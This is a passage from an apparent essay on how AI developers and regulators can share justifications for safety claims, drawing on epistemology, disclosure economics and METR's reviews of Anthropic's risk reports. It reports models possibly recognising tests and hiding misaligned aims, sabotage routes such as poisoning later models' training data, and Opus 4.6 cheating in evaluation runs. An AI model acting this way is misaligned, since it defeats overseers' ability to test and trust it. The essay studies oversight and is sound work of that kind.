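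On Kelly's view, a regulator who mistakenly thinks that failed trials never support a claim of inability should revise her view more than the developer should, but she is poorly placed to see this. A supporter of Elga can say that his rule is useful because people can follow it without knowing who made the mistake. Kelly can answer that a rule may be easy to follow and still give the wrong result. Kelly seems right about what the evidence supports, but the regulator cannot use his view to decide how much to revise hers until she knows whether her own standard is sound.

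Elga himself would not apply equal weight to many disputes about standards. In his example, two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion and about a range of related moral and factual questions. Ann therefore thinks Beth is wrong about most of what bears on the issue and has no reason to regard her as a peer. Similarly, a regulator who rejects the developer's standard presumably thinks the engineers have misjudged every safety argument that relied on it. She would need evidence of their reliability that did not depend on that standard to count them as peers.

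Scientists in contested fields often doubt that their critics are peers. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 3,367 people, including climate scientists, climate policy experts and astrophysicists, on whether learning that equally well-informed experts disagreed sometimes made them less confident. Climate scientists averaged 3.6 on a seven-point scale, slightly on the "disagree" side, and astrophysicists were the only group inclined to move towards their peers' views. Climate scientists were also more likely than astrophysicists to wonder whether a dissenter was really well informed. Beebe and colleagues suggest that this is unsurprising in a field where ideological pundits pose as experts. A regulator who deals with interested parties every day may also come to doubt that people who disagree with her are well informed, which would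 mislead her when the developer was right.

### Scoring past predictions

The regulator can score the developer's predictions without accepting its methods, provided the two sides agree about what happened. Goldman used eclipses to show how a novice can check an expert's record without having the expert's knowledge. Someone who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

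Suppose the developer has released twenty earlier models. For each, it published a 90% probability that outsiders would not find, within six months, a dangerous ability that its tests had missed. If outsiders found such an ability in two of the twenty models, the developer's probabilities were about right. If they found such an ability in eight of the models, its predictions came true only 60% of the time, and it was badly overconfident.

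The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how accurate stated probabilities are. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. If the developer makes 20 predictions at 90% confidence and two are wrong, it scores (18 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²)/20, or 0.09. If eight are wrong, it scores 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

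This record covers only what outsiders found, and a model may have an ability that nobody finds. A regulator who doubts that failed attempts show inability can therefore doubt the outsiders' failed attempts too. Even so, a poor score would count against the developer by anyone's standards, and a good one would show that the developer's tests catch in advance what determined outsiders can discover.

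The developer also has to publish specific predictions in advance, or it can advertise the ones that came true and leave out the rest. A good record with earlier models may not carry over to a model that is better at recognising tests. The regulator's own record deserves the same scrutiny, but it is harder to assess because she will probably find out if she licenses a dangerous system, but may never find out that a system she refused was harmless, since it may never be used.

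Track records are least informative about rare disasters. Suppose the developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year and a critic puts it at 1 in 100. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.9% if the developer is right and 90.4% if the critic is right. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so such a decade hardly favours the developer. To reach the ratio of 20 that the developer claimed for its trials, the regulator would need about 300 years without a catastrophe.

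A short record can still rule out problems that would show up quickly and often. In a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This was reasonable, but two of the eight routes to disaster covered in the report could cause harm much later: hiding flaws in code to help future misaligned models, and poisoning the training data of later models. A developer can improve on such evidence by predicting how often minor incidents will happen, though these predictions help assess the risk of major incidents only if both kinds have the same causes.

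### What silence reveals

The regulator also has to consider what the developer has left out. Two economists, Sanford Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that under certain conditions a seller cannot gain by withholding information. Suppose a safety test gives every model a grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and that all five grades are equally common. Each developer knows its grade and can either prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie. The reasoning goes as follows:

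1. If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would expect an average grade of 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by disclosing it.
2. Silence would then mean a grade of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so developers with a 3 would disclose.
3. Silence would now mean 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so developers with a 2 would disclose.
4. Only developers with a 1 have no reason to disclose, so the regulator should treat silence as a 1.

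The regulator learns every grade without the power to demand any. But this depends on several assumptions, and the one most likely to fail is that she knows the developer has a result to disclose. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test. She can't distinguish them from developers withholding a low grade, so she expects a model whose developer stays silent to have a grade of about 2.6. Developers with a 1 or a 2 therefore do better by staying silent, while those with a 3 or more still disclose. A developer can also choose not to run a test whose result it would rather not have.

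Disclosure may also be expensive or dangerous. If publishing a test would teach criminals how to carry out an attack, a developer might withhold even an excellent result, and the regulator could not infer much from the developer's silence. Some audiences are also too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) describes a disclosure game in which players who received information were not suspicious enough of silence, and players who withheld bad news profited.

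Finally, the audience has to be able to check what a developer discloses. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had postponed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A penalty for lying can therefore partly substitute for an inspection.

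Disclosure by some companies can put pressure on others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. If a fifth developer of similar size refused such a request, it would find it harder to argue that no developer grants this access.

### A test designed to win approval

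A developer can influence the regulator even if it publishes every result and she interprets them all correctly. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow proved this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), using the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant. The numbers in their example also apply to a developer seeking a licence.

Suppose 30% of systems are safe, and the regulator approves a system if the probability that it is safe is at least 50%. With no test, she would refuse every system. With a perfect test, she would approve 30% of them. The developer does better with a test that passes every safe system and three in seven of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 systems, the results are:

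| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Unsafe | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A system that passes has a 30/60, or 50%, chance of being safe, so the regulator approves it. The developer wins approval 60% of the time, although half of the approved systems are unsafe. The regulator knows exactly how the test works and reasons correctly.

No test could get the regulator to approve more systems. Averaged over all the possible results, her probability that a system is safe has to equal the 30% she started with. She approves a system only if the result raises that probability to at least 50%, so she can approve at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of systems. The developer reaches this maximum with a test that passes every safe system and just enough unsafe ones that a system that passes is 50% likely to be safe.

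The test is worth nothing to the regulator. Without it she would wrongly refuse 30 systems in every 100, and with it she wrongly approves 30. Her threshold of 50% means that she considers these two errors equally bad.

She could do much better by announcing a stricter threshold and keeping to it. If she approves only systems with at least a 90% chance of being safe, the developer's best test passes every safe system and one in 21 of the unsafe ones. She then approves about 33 systems in every 100, of which about three are unsafe. This gives her a reason to demand more evidence than the harms of wrong decisions alone would justify. The strategy works only if the developer believes she will stick to it, and she would be tempted to approve a system with a 60% chance of being safe. If nobody can build such a good test, she will also refuse many safe systems.

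Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the developer commits itself to a test and reports whatever it finds. The regulator is worse off if the developer secretly selects which results to report. Suppose the developer runs the test up to three times, with independent results, and reports only the first pass. An unsafe system would then pass about 81% of the time, and a reported pass would mean only a 35% chance that the system was safe, while the regulator would still believe the chance was 50%. Registering tests in advance would expose the hidden runs, but it would not prevent the developer from openly designing an easy test, so the regulator also needs some say in the design.

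### METR's findings about Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published two reviews that compared what Anthropic had told the public with what the company knew. They concerned a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for how much AI is speeding up its own research. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the difference.

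Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that the leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR had access to a private version of the report and to other internal data. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated that the private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

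In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic intended as an early warning. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

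Anthropic's statement was true on its own figures, since 1.97 is less than 2. A sceptical reader of the kind Grossman and Milgrom describe would have guessed that the figure was close to 2, because a company whose figure was 1.3 could have made a better impression by writing "less than 1.5". A more innocent explanation is that the threshold was a factor of 2 and Anthropic was reporting which side it thought it was on, since nobody can measure the acceleration to two decimal places. According to a passage quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Still, a reader who took "less than a factor of 2" to mean a comfortable margin was mistaken, and could only have learned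 this from someone with access to the private figures.

METR's October estimate came from about eleven weeks of work with internal data and roughly fifteen interviews with key staff. Outsiders can check only part of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show other companies how to go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. But he accepted that the redactions make it "harder for others to check METR's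 work".

McCandlish's defence has some force. If publication would speed up Anthropic's rivals, a candid company would redact the details too, so a reader should not treat these gaps as the bad news that the disclosure result suggests. But a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same explanation, and nobody can test it without seeing the redacted material. METR saw that material, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. The reader therefore knows that the evidence exists and has METR's word for what it supports. METR had worse terms in October, when *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but when a company has a veto,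 the reviews that are published may be the more favourable ones.

Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR acknowledges readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. They can at least ask Goldman's questions about METR. KSL reports that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews. But the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. On the other hand, it published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic in the month the company planned to sell shares to the public.

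METR's record is short but fairly good. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's previous risk report and objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. By October METR was finding such an acceleration. It had also caught Anthropic counting a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. That slip and the August wording apparently both made the situation look more reassuring than it was, though two examples are too few to establish a bias. METR has made forecasting errors too. thezvi notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which at least suggests that METR did not simply find what it was looking for.

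On 10 November, five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had now met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. It also acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them. Zinner points out that the prospectus does not specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when, so outsiders cannot score the prediction.

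## What makes a justification shared by a community

A developer and a regulator may agree that a model is harmless but agree about very little else. In May 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's low estimate of one risk but thought the evidence Anthropic gave for it was inadequate. Whether two such parties share a justification depends on what they have in common besides the conclusion. Philosophers have asked similar questions about citizens who support the same law and committees that reach a joint verdict.

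### Sharing an argument without sharing a standard

A developer and a regulator share a conclusion if both believe that the model cannot carry out the attack, and they share evidence if both have the results of the 300 trials. To share an argument, they also have to accept the same steps from that evidence to that conclusion. The FDA's statisticians and pharmacologists had the same data on aducanumab but argued from it in different ways. To share a standard, the developer and regulator would also have to apply the same rule to other arguments, including ones nobody has made yet.

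Suppose the developer adds a study in which its tests caught all 97 models that engineers had trained to hide an ability. On the earlier figures, this would make the regulator 99% confident that the model is harmless. The developer may consider the study unnecessary, but it can still accept the longer argument. Both then share a justification, although they will disagree again about the next model if the developer leaves the study out.

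For a developer and a regulator to share a justification, they need an argument that meets both their standards, which is easier to find than a common standard. Looking for one helps if the regulator thinks the developer's argument is incomplete. But if she rejects a step the argument depends on, more evidence of the same kind will not help, and the developer has to find a different argument.

### Consensus and convergence

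Political philosophers who think a law should be justifiable to everyone who has to obey it disagree about whether those people need the same reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, consensus theorists hold that such justifications consist of shared or accessible reasons, while convergence theorists also allow reasons that people do not share. A religious citizen and an atheist might support the same law against usury, one because of scripture and the other because of its effects on the poor, and a convergence theorist can count the law as justified to both. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* defends this position, which it attributes to Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier among others, but acknowledges that most political liberals reject it.

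In his account of public justification, John Rawls thought that citizens should settle fundamental political questions with reasons that others could reasonably be expected to accept. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he applied this requirement to standards of evidence as well as moral principles. Citizens may appeal to common sense and to the methods and conclusions of science, provided these are not controversial. In a safety dispute, the developer therefore cannot present its tests as uncontroversial science while experts disagree about whether models hide their abilities, but the regulator's rule against relying on such tests is no less controversial.

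*Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* explains Vallier's finer distinctions between kinds of reasons. In his terms, a reason is shareable if everyone could accept it as their own, accessible if everyone could see that it is a good reason by common standards, and intelligible if everyone could see that it is a good reason by the standards of the person who offers it. The 300 trials are intelligible to the regulator because she understands why someone with the developer's standard finds them convincing, but they are not accessible to her if she and the developer share no standard by which the trials are a good reason.

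Convergence theorists require only that people's reasons be intelligible to one another. This makes sense for laws, since the aim is to avoid coercing people on grounds they reject, and each person has grounds of her own. It makes similar sense for a licence. The developer might support a limited trial because it thinks the model is harmless, and the regulator because she thinks the controls around it would stop an attack. But if the regulator merely finds the developer's reason intelligible, she learns why the developer believes the model is harmless without gaining any reason to believe it herself. Convergence can justify their joint decision, and both may have justified beliefs, but they do not share a justification for them.

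Convergence can also work against approval. A public justification can be defeated by new information. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a shared commitment to justice supports a poverty programme until other programmes turn out to reduce poverty more effectively. Gaus and Vallier let unshared reasons count against a law as well as for it, so a regulator's private doubt could block a licence even if nobody else found it convincing.

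A developer that knows what the regulator finds convincing could also give her an argument it does not believe. Rawls allowed people to argue from premises they reject, which he called conjecture, as long as they were open about it. Such openness is especially important in a safety case. If the engineers who ran a study of the model's internal workings think it is worthless, and the developer includes it only because the regulator trusts such studies, she would want to know what the engineers think.

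Convergence can give a third party better evidence than consensus because the two sides agree for different reasons. Suppose a minister starts at even odds that the model is harmless. She accepts the developer's likelihood ratio of 20 for the trials, and a ratio of 10 for a separate study of the training data that convinced the regulator. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely, her odds rise to 200 to 1, a probability of 99.5%. If both sides had relied on the trials alone, she would have reached only 95.2%. However, she has to trust both kinds of evidence. If she instead accepts each side's objections to the other's evidence, she learns nothing from either.

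### Reasons that nobody could reasonably reject

Catherine Elgin holds that the reasons that make a claim acceptable are public, and that evidence supports a conclusion only if other competent members of the community could not reasonably reject the inference. This test resembles T. M. Scanlon's for moral principles and does not require everyone to agree. New Books Network's *Catherine Elgin, "Epistemic Ecology" (MIT Press, 2025)* describes her recent book as a model of how individuals correct themselves using standards their community endorses, and also contribute to those standards.

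Of the two regulators considered earlier, the one who received a misleading report about the tests can reasonably reject the developer's inference until somebody corrects the report. The other, who holds that failed trials never support a claim of inability, also rejects the inference, but perhaps not reasonably. If that rejection is unreasonable, the developer's argument could pass Elgin's test even though the regulator still rejects it, and the community could count it as a public justification that one of its members had failed to appreciate.

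The difficulty is deciding what is reasonable. Elgin describes a similar problem in *Persistent disagreement*, an essay on peers who disagree. If Jack and Jill have the same evidence and each holds firm, as Kelly's view seems to recommend, each has to regard the other as irrational, and nobody can tell which of them is rational without working out which is right. The developer and the regulator are in the same position. They disagree about whether the regulator's rejection is reasonable because they disagree about whether the tests work.

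What a community considers reasonable depends on who belongs to it. A rule against relying on tests at the point of deployment might seem eccentric to AI developers but would seem ordinary to aviation engineers. Each party therefore has an interest in how widely the community is drawn, and Elgin's test cannot be used to decide who belongs without some prior idea of who is competent.

It may be easier to find procedures that nobody could reasonably reject. For AI systems that evaluate arguments, *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) proposes procedural norms that participants in a shared inquiry could not reasonably reject, in preference to rules laid down from a privileged standpoint. One norm requires these systems to judge an argument separately from its source. In a study Loi cites, the model GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument at 0.64 on average when it was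 attributed to College Republicans and 0.36 when the identical text was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group.

If a developer and a regulator both adopted that requirement, the regulator would separate her suspicion of the developer from her assessment of its reasoning, and the developer would stop dismissing her objections as typical of an official. But they could follow it perfectly and still disagree about the 300 trials, because the requirement does not determine how much weight to give a failed trial.

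### When a group is justified

The developer and the regulator are organisations, and it is not obvious what it takes for an organisation to believe something, let alone justifiably. Margaret Gilbert argued in *On Social Facts* (1989) that a group believes a claim when its members have jointly and openly committed to accepting it as a body. On this account, a panel could believe that a model is safe even if every member privately doubted it. Some critics reply that Gilbert has described acceptance rather than belief, and the example suggests they have a point.

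Frederick Schmitt extended this approach to justification in 1994. On his account, a group has a reason only if its members would jointly accept it as the group's reason. Jennifer Lackey objects that this lets a group make its beliefs better justified by ignoring evidence against them. If a company's directors agreed to disregard an engineer's report of a dangerous result, the report would not be among the company's reasons, and the company's belief that the model is safe could remain justified.

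In *Social Process Reliabilism* (2014), Alvin Goldman proposed roughly that a group is better justified in a belief the more of its members justifiably hold it and the fewer justifiably reject it. He imagined a hundred museum guards, of whom twenty have good evidence that a guard called Albert is planning a theft, another twenty that Bernard is, and another twenty that Cecil is. Sixty guards are therefore justified in believing that one of their colleagues is planning a theft. On Goldman's principle, this counts in favour of the group's being justified too, although at least eighty guards have no good evidence against any given suspect. But if each set of evidence also indicated that the thief was working alone, the sixty guards could not all be right about who it was, and pooling their evidence would weaken the case against each suspect.

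Lackey designed the account in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) to catch such problems. It requires that a significant share of the members whose views matter to the group's decisions justifiably believe the claim, and that their grounds fit together. It also requires that the claim would still be probable if the members shared all their relevant evidence and discussed it rationally. On this account, the engineer's report would count against the company even if the directors never opened it. A regulator therefore has reason to ask what the engineers know as well as what the company has concluded.

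*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) defines collective justification as justification distributed across a community. This definition fits a long safety case, since no single reader may understand all of its statistics, security engineering and biology. Hila requires people either to understand the basis for a claim or to check consistently that its source is reliable. A regulator could rely on the developer's statisticians if she had found them reliable. She cannot rely on them for the disputed inference, because she has considered the developer's method and concluded that it is unreliable.

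### Three reviewers and two grounds

A small panel shows how far these accounts can come apart. The example follows the work of Christian List and Philip Pettit on group judgement. Suppose three reviewers agree that a system is safe if, and only if, at least one of two claims holds. Claim A is that the model cannot carry out the attack, and claim B is that the controls around it would stop the attack. They vote as follows:

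| | A: the model cannot do it | B: the controls would stop it | The system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 3 | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The panel's majority views are inconsistent even though each reviewer's views are consistent. A majority thinks the system is safe, but majorities reject each of the only two grounds for thinking so. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent group judgements on connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views and treats all members and all questions equally. The panel could vote only on the conclusion and approve the system, or vote only on the grounds and refuse it.

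Reviewers 1 and 2 converge on the conclusion that the system is safe, but each rejects the other's reason. The case against relying on their agreement is that both objections could be right. If the model can carry out the attack, as reviewer 2 believes, and the controls would not stop it, as reviewer 1 believes, the system is dangerous.

On Gilbert's account, the panel believes the system is safe if its members jointly commit to that verdict. Goldman's principle gives the belief a fair degree of justification if both reviewers in the majority have good grounds. On Lackey's account, the justification depends on what happens when the reviewers share their evidence. If reviewer 1 voted against B only because nobody had shown her how the controls work, the pooled evidence might support both claims. But if she has watched the controls fail, and reviewer 2 has watched the model succeed, the panel's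 belief would no longer be justified after they shared what they saw.

Votes also don't record how confident the reviewers are. Suppose reviewers give a ground they accept a 90% probability and one they reject 10%, and the two grounds are independent. Reviewers 1 and 2 each give the system a 91% chance of being safe, and reviewer 3 gives it 19%, so the average is 67%. If the panel instead averages the probabilities for each ground first, it gets about 37% for both A and B, which makes the chance that at least one holds about 60%. Two unlikely grounds can make a conclusion more likely than not, so the majority's position is less absurd than the table suggests. But both figures are far below even the developer's 90% approval threshold, while a vote on the conclusion would approve the system by two to one.

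### Longino's conditions

Helen Longino looks at how a community deals with criticism instead of how it combines opinions. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she gives four conditions that a community should meet if its agreement is to count as more than shared prejudice:

1. Venues: there are recognised places for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions.
2. Uptake: members respond to criticism, and their beliefs change over time because of it.
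3. Public standards: there are publicly stated standards that critics can appeal to and by which members evaluate claims.
4. Tempered equality: nobody's view prevails because of power or status, though the community can give more weight to people who know more.

A developer may do better commercially by leaving an objection unanswered. *Scientific Community* (2017) argues that neither self-interest nor the wish for truth always explains why an individual scientist should behave responsibly, and that members of a well-designed scientific community also have moral obligations to one another. A developer that wants others to rely on its safety case arguably takes on a similar obligation to answer their objections.

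One objection to Longino's conditions is that they presuppose agreement that the developer and the regulator lack. The third condition requires public standards, but the two disagree about which standards to have. The second, which requires a community to respond to criticism, is no easier to apply. If the developer answers the regulator's doubt about hidden abilities by running another thousand trials, it will think it has responded to her criticism, but she will think it has missed the point.

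Longino can reply that members of a community do not need to agree on every standard, because they can criticise one standard by appealing to others. This answer works well when the regulator would accept a study of how often the tests miss hidden abilities, since both sides can use its results to argue about the tests. It helps little with a regulator who rejects every inference from a model's behaviour. Such a regulator would share too few standards with the developer for either to criticise the other effectively, and the two would hardly be one community in Longino's sense. Meeting Longino's conditions also does not guarantee truth, since an open, responsive and fair community can still make a mistake that none of its members notices.

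### METR's first two reviews

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk, and these reviews can show what an outside reviewer and a developer come to share. METR is a nonprofit, not a regulator, so it cannot refuse Anthropic a licence or compel it to hand over documents. Its staff also have much the same technical background as Anthropic's researchers. Its reviews therefore test these ideas about shared justification under fairly favourable conditions.

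The earliest of the three is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025). Anthropic described the report under review, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations it might later have under its safety policy. Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 taking misaligned actions that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR agreed, largely on the basis of the evidence and reasoning Anthropic had presented.

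The two sides reached this position partly by changing the argument. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3, some of them new. For example, Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the models to hide suspicious reasoning. Models like these write out their reasoning before they answer, and they may learn to hide suspicious reasoning if training penalises it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

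Even then, Anthropic and METR did not share the whole argument. Anthropic had treated the ease of tricking Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans, but METR thought this was barely evidence. METR also thought the model might have learned to recognise tests and conceal misaligned aims without writing anything revealing, though it considered this unlikely given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. It found the remaining argument strong enough to accept the conclusion. This is close to what political philosophers call consensus, except that one side would have left out a few steps.

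By March 2026 there was less agreement about the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerned a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it had two major objections: Anthropic's tests of the model's aims could be misleading if the model recognised them as tests, and Anthropic had offered very little evidence of limits on what the model might be able to do by itself. In its own measurements of the two models' abilities, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which its predecessor did, although it had not checked the two models' runs in the same way.

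Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of METR's review. METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues, and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on one of Anthropic's four central claims, that its training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous aims. METR remained "uncertain" about another claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from Anthropic's tests. METR could still accept the conclusion because it had other support, including the model's record in public use.

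Some of the agreement rested on information that only Anthropic and METR had. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and its private answers led METR to withdraw or downgrade several issues. Anthropic also disclosed that a test of covert sabotage had been flawed and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse on it than reported. This slightly reduced METR's worry about the model's abilities, but slightly increased its expectation that other experiments contained undetected errors. A reader of the published reports could trust METR and share its conclusion without having METR's justification for it.

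### The survey of sixteen employees

In May, METR and Anthropic shared a conclusion but not the justification for it. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, mainly because the model was not close to fully automating such work. Anthropic could no longer show this with tests alone. The model scored 0.613 on one internal set of research tasks, just above 0.6, the score at which Anthropic had decided the test could no longer rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher.

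Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether improvements to the software around the model could, within three months, enable it to replace an entry-level researcher. According to the report, none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But five had first answered differently. Three had said it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five, and in March METR understood that all of them had then changed their answers. Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

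METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists further faults in the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 0.1%. The survey's introduction described it as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and its most important question was under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied more risk, which could have put pressure on them to reconsider. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

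The survey is somewhat better evidence than these faults suggest. Replacing an entry-level researcher is much easier than automating all research, so a 45% chance of the first is compatible with a far smaller chance of the second. METR also doubted that staff could accurately judge how AI affected their work, citing its experience of trials with software developers. But in its best-known trial, from 2025, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have overestimated the model, and their negative answers would be more reassuring. Neither point shows that the risk was very low, because the survey provides no basis for narrowing "less than 50%" to a figure that small.

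METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied substantially on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It was also "uncertain" about the inference that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research.

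This is a mild form of convergence. In the political examples, each side has a reason that the other cannot accept. Here, nothing suggests that Anthropic would have rejected METR's evaluations or the record of public use, and it could have included both in its own report. The two organisations could therefore have shared a justification, although the document under review did not contain one.

Anthropic's expected corrections would not have supplied a shared justification. METR published a second version of the review that left out two issues because it expected Anthropic to state that one participant had never directly answered and that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software. These changes would make the description of the survey more accurate without making the survey better evidence. METR's verdict on the argument was the same in both versions.

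METR's agreement also covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" to "low" and said it was less confident in its assessment, partly because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements, according to a Benzinga story on Webull. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company made the same change to its misalignment rating after a series of cybersecurity incidents. METR's May agreement was therefore of limited use by the summer for judging Opus 4.6's successors.

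### Whether METR and Anthropic form a community

The two organisations partly meet Longino's conditions. They had venues for criticism, including the published reviews and a shared channel for discussing drafts. But the public venue depended on Anthropic's permission, since it could have vetoed publication of the March and May reviews. Outside review was also not automatic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so at the time.

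The revisions show that Anthropic responded to criticism, but some objections lasted. In October 2025, METR rated as significant the possibility that models recognise when they are being tested, and the main disagreement the following March centred on the same problem. Anthropic had discussed it in the meantime and relied on freshly generated test scenarios to reduce it, but METR expected models to recognise those as artificial too.

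Their public standards were incomplete. METR published the scale it used, which defines a "critical" issue as one severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion, and it found no critical issues in the three reviews. But Anthropic never specified what kind or frequency of misaligned behaviour would be evidence of dangerous aims, so a critic could not point to a result that would refute the company's argument. Anthropic also had more authority than expertise justified, because it decided what METR could see. METR could not verify some of the figures it received in 2025, and at the time of writing it had interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers.

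Even so, METR and Anthropic had enough in common to argue productively, and more than a developer may have with a regulator who rejects its standards. That limits how far their agreement can justify belief for such a regulator. METR replaced an inadequate survey with its own evaluations and a record of uneventful public use. Both are evidence about what a model has failed to do so far. A regulator who thinks no amount of such evidence can support a claim this serious would reject METR's reasons for the conclusion along with Anthropic's.

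## How rules and reviewers create common standards

A developer and a regulator who disagree about standards can still adopt a common one for deciding on a licence. They can agree on criteria before testing, ask a third party to repeat or inspect the work, or use a check that doesn't depend on trusting the developer. Any of these can settle what the regulator should accept. But industries have sometimes agreed on bad standards, and a common standard gives the regulator a reason to believe the developer's conclusion only if the standard is good.

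### Criteria agreed in advance

Prescriptive rules specify what a firm must do. An AI regulator could, for example, require every model to fail 300 trials on an official set of tasks. Goal-setting rules specify what a firm must achieve and leave it to choose the means and argue that they work. Britain regulates nuclear sites mainly by setting goals. The law requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, which roughly means taking a further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), an earlier guide for inspectors, a safety case has to show that the operator has done this. The operator chooses its format and level of detail.

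Even so, operators cannot use whatever standards they like. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects them to identify hazards systematically, support their claims with evidence, and follow recognised engineering practice or explain why doing so would be grossly disproportionate. Western European nuclear regulators have also agreed on safety levels, which the Office treats as good practice in Britain. An operator and an inspector who disagree about a cooling pump can therefore often consult a code that both accept, while an AI developer and its regulator have much less shared guidance to consult.

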